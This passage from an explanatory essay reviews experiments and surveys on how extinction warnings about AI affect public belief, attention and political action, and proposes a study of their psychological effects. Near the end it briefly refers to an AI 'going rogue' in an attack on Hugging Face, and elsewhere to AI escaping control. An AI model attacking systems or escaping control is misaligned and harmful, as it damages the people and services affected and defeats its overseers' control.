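Opinium relied on Britons' own reports that the warnings had changed how much they used AI. Experiments do not depend on people's own explanations. Several teams have run experiments on extinction warnings, and two speakers at Harvard surveyed their audience before and after a talk.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Critics often say that doom statements draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American.

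The two political scientists randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. In the first experiment, people then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely such outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, included all three ratings.

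The table shows how far the answers of people who read the extinction headlines differed from those of people who read nothing.

| What people rated | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
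| impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point and the others not changing. The effect is modest, but reading five headlines takes only a minute or two.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, three or four would still pass the usual 5% test by chance, so they corrected their results for the number of tests. Both figures in the first row and the +0.18 below them remained significant after the correction, but the −0.42 narrowly missed. It is the only sign of distraction in the table, and it may have appeared because almost anything seems minor just after reading about extinction. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each to rate every harm instead of one.

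If anything, the +0.18 suggests the opposite, since people who had just read about one danger from AI also found the others a little more plausible. All the groups rated present harms as likelier than existential ones. Hoes fairly summarized the results in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

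However, a person can rate many dangers as serious, while a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike AI, makes this point and concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to regulators' attention, funding and expertise.

In 2023, when extinction first became a prominent subject, governments and funders paid attention to both present harms and catastrophic dangers. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, far more per year than its previous grant. The Biden administration's executive order on AI, issued in October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at which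 three of the four sessions on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers, because the organisers thought other bodies were handling present harms. None of this shows what governments and funders would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes, premise by premise, the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics point, for example, to the money invested in AI while people were talking about extinction. But ChatGPT could have caused both, and more investment need not make anyone neglect present harms. According to the paper, such talk could still distract if it is abstract, deals only with future systems and plays down current harm. Coxon's warning does not fit that description, since he cited the attack on Hugging Face as evidence.

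Three weeks after his post, the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) repeated the charge, arguing that such warnings distract from job losses and the environmental damage done by data centres. It also complained that politicians were competing to propose laws to rein in AI research. The data centre example is weak, since most Americans still objected to building them rapidly. The complaint about politicians is harder to answer, because nobody has compared what their bills covered before and after the post.

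### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of the physics department, who raised counterarguments, and took questions for about 13 more. One counterargument was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience filled in the same anonymous questionnaire before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares (2026) reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

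Kestin and Soares asked people for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies developed it "largely unimpeded". Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70% and still expect humanity to survive. About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 completed the first questionnaire and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match both questionnaires for 89 people.

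People chose one of seven ranges instead of giving a number. Before the talk the median answer, that of the person in the middle when all 89 are in order, was 40–60%. Afterwards it was 60–80%. Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint and described this as a rise from 50% to 70%. The coding can make a small change look large and hide a bigger one:

from 59% to 61%: coded as 50% to 70%, a rise of 20 points

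from 41% to 59%: coded as 50% both times, no change

The median can therefore jump 20 points because a few people near the middle crossed a boundary. The mean is a better guide, and it rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. It depends on the same midpoints, but errors in both directions partly cancel out. Most people (54 of the 89) chose the same range twice, 29 chose a higher one and six a lower one. If those 35 had each moved by a single range, the mean could have risen by at most:

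(29 × 20 − 6 × 10) ÷ 89 ≈ 5.8 points

The actual rise was slightly larger, so at least one person moved up by more than one range.

| How much people had heard about the subject before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| a moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| a great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| "expert level" | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

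The remaining person had heard nothing and moved up. If people who change their minds are equally likely to go either way, nine newcomers would all move up by chance once in 512 times (2⁹), and two experts would both move down once in four times, so the experts' result is very weak evidence. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the counterarguments. They also asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, when people whom Soares had just startled may have been more inclined to say they had known little.

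The audience was very unusual. Their median answer before Soares spoke was already 50%. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023 to a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded. Of the 89, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Newcomers who choose to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may also be readier to believe it than newcomers who don't.

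Another 40 people completed the first questionnaire but not the second. Some may have left because they were unconvinced. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise for everyone who completed the first questionnaire would be:

(6.4 × 89) ÷ 129 ≈ 4.4 points

There was also no control group, so some of the audience might have raised their estimates after an hour of thinking about AI, whoever was speaking. Kestin and Soares report that the data are 3,734 times as likely under their best-fitting hypothesis as they would be if people were equally likely to move up or down. That is strong evidence that estimates in the room rose, but it doesn't show whether they rose because of a good argument or out of politeness towards the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the possibility of social pressure, which anonymity reduces but does not remove. They still take it as a sign of real changes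 of belief that people who raised their estimates also tended to report more confidence, but people trying to please the speaker might have raised both.

Soares also had a campaign to promote, and he and Kestin were assessing an event at which they had both appeared. They published the question wording, the counts and a list of limitations, so readers can check most of their reasoning. An independent team could do better by letting people register for a talk, randomly sending half of them to a lecture on something else, and surveying everyone again a month later. Kestin and Soares did no follow-up, so nobody knows how long the 6-point change lasted.

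In a pilot experiment by Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79% then said they had become more concerned. But asking people whether something has just changed their minds encourages them to say yes, as Opinium's question about the warnings may also have done.

### Fear, hope and a nerve agent

Few experiments compare different ways of giving the warning. In one, described in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles said that AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. One focused only on the danger, one emphasised promising work to prevent it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

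The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of its readers chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group, who read nothing. The share who chose 1 was a third of the control group's. But readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

She also asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support for it. The hopeful article increased it most, though the differences between the three were too small to be reliable. Readers of the hopeful article were also more inclined to think that regulation would work. The frightening article most increased support for a six-month pause in AI development. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles also intended slightly more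 strongly to look up the subject and talk about it over the next six months.

That is some evidence against LeCun's claim that pessimists give up, though intending to read more is a very small commitment. Johanna warned that this was her first such study and that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. One reader pointed out that the study used a single article for each emotion, so any other difference between the texts could have produced the results.

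The choice of story also matters, because people respond more strongly to an identifiable victim than to a statistic like extinction. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with several short narratives. The most compelling was about one person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That story was fictional and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. In TIME, Yudkowsky also wrote about an individual, a child who had lost a tooth.

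### Do extinction warnings move people to act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners who want political action on AI should mostly stop talking about extinction. They accept that the danger is real, but think the message has never produced lasting mobilisation, for three psychological reasons:

- people defend themselves against reminders of their own death, so a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may catch their attention before they dismiss it;
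- people underestimate exponential growth, so an account of AI that rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic;
- people engage most with what relates to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

They also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letter, the extinction statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots.

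Their main test was a survey of 1,063 Americans that October. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed each person 15 sets of four. From each set, people picked the message most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

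This method is good at ranking messages, but it cannot measure how many people each one would persuade. Suppose 30% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 25% after reading about extinction. If everyone found the jobs message slightly more compelling, the extinction message would lose every comparison, even though it would bring in five signatures for every six from the jobs message. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include a control group that saw no message, and they did not ask anyone to sign a petition. Their focus groups also revealed a difficulty with jobs, the winning theme. People cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of losing them as a political matter, and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

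Social Change Lab, a British research group, planned to assign people at random to read about different harms and then measure their real actions as well as their intentions, according to its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*. A tech founder's essay on LessWrong, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), describes the resulting trial of 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which fits the many angry comments that Shin and colleagues found under frightening food videos.

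The essay gives the overall share who signed but not the share in each group, so it does not show how many people signed after reading about extinction. Its index scores are not percentages of people. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) gives a different account of Social Change Lab's research, in which AI-enabled warfare causes the most concern and is therefore the most likely to cause protest. The two accounts may describe different measures, since the danger that worries people most is not necessarily the one they will do the most about.

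The essay is also less reliable on trends. It cites the Seismic Foundation for a fall in concern about losing control of AI from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach, who works for the foundation, wrote with his colleagues that such concern was holding steady at around 60%.

Protest turnout gives a rough check on the experiments. In February 2026 around 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other companies in London. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls it the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. The essay contrasts the march with a petition against a proposed data centre in Pennsylvania, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison favours the petition, since signing takes much less effort than marching and the residents had a specific decision to block. Even so, 300 is a small number after three years of warnings.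 Only about half of the marchers came from PauseAI. The other half came from Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, and the two groups organised the march together even though their causes are supposed to compete for attention.

### After September 2026

The week after Coxon's post tested public reaction in a way that Trippenbach and colleagues could not have. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* reported that two parents approached Representative Josh Gottheimer at his daughter's field hockey game to ask, "What is going on?" He heard similar questions all week, and a pastor in Miami got several from his congregation. About half the customers of a company that makes compliance software for medical devices raised worries about AI in calls. The director of *The AI Doc*, who had expected his film to make a bigger impact in March, started getting calls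 from friends and family. Soares said the message "never broke containment until now".

These stories count against the strongest version of the psychological argument, that most people cannot engage with the idea of extinction, but they are compatible with the narrower claim that the message does not mobilise people for long. Trippenbach and colleagues expected bold warnings to attract attention at first and then lose it. Asking a congressman a question is a small political act, and one week is too short to show whether people will join a group, vote on the issue or keep calling. When a counsellor in Detroit sent Coxon's CNN interview to her group chats, a few friends agreed with her and others thought of her as "the weird friend".

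Their theory may explain the change. They discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that shifted public opinion although its subject was mass death. They answer that people in 1983 had learned about Hiroshima at school, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. By that reasoning, a warning about rogue AI should work better once people have seen an AI go rogue, as they had by the time Coxon posted.

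Trippenbach and colleagues could check this by repeating their work. If searches for "AI regulation" rose in September and stayed up through the winter, the warnings or the hacking had a lasting effect on what people wanted to know. A new message test could compare extinction messages with and without a mention of the attack on Hugging Face. If only the message that mentioned the attack did better than extinction messages did in 2025, the improvement would be due to the attack.

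### The experiment nobody has run

None of these researchers measured distress. Johanna asked people how much fear and hope they felt while reading, and Social Change Lab recorded emotions such as anger. Hoes and Gilardi asked about feelings towards AI in their second experiment, but their article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact. Nobody asked participants whether they were sleeping, working normally or planning for the future, or whether they felt hopeless a week later. So no experiment supports or contradicts the claim that doom statements make people ill or make them give up.

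A suitable experiment would need at least four groups. The first would read a doom statement, such as Hubinger's estimate. The second would read the same statement with an added sentence saying that nothing can be done, and the third would read it with a proposed remedy, such as Soares's treaty. The fourth would read a text of the same length on another subject. Researchers would give everyone standard questionnaires on anxiety, sleep and hopelessness before the reading and again a day, a week and a month later. They would also record actions, such as signing a petition or contributing to a pension.

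Serious distress is fairly rare, so the groups would have to be large. Suppose 10% of people have a high anxiety score in an ordinary month, and a doom statement raises that to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, researchers would need in each group:

2.8² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,800 people

Four groups would total about 15,300 people, about 40% more than Hoes and Gilardi used in all three of their experiments. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants, or roughly $8 each. At that rate, recruitment would cost about $126,000 before any follow-up. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take only about 700 people per group.

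Ethics would be a bigger obstacle than money. A researcher who expects a text to make some readers ill should hesitate to show it to participants, and would probably have to exclude people with OCD or severe anxiety, who are likely to be the most vulnerable. The text would also have to be one that people could easily come across anyway, and anyone who became distressed would need quick access to help.

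Another way is to invite people instead of assigning them. Netflix was due to release *The AI Doc* later in September. Researchers could have encouraged a random half of a large panel to watch it, then compared everyone they invited with everyone they did not, whether or not they watched. If the invitation raised viewing from 5% to 35%, and poor sleep was 0.6 points more common among the people invited, the effect on those who watched because of the invitation would be:

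0.6 ÷ (0.35 − 0.05) = 2 points

Anyone who dreaded the subject could decline to take part. That makes the method kinder, but researchers would learn less about people like the mother in New Hampshire, who might well have avoided the film and still read the forecasts.
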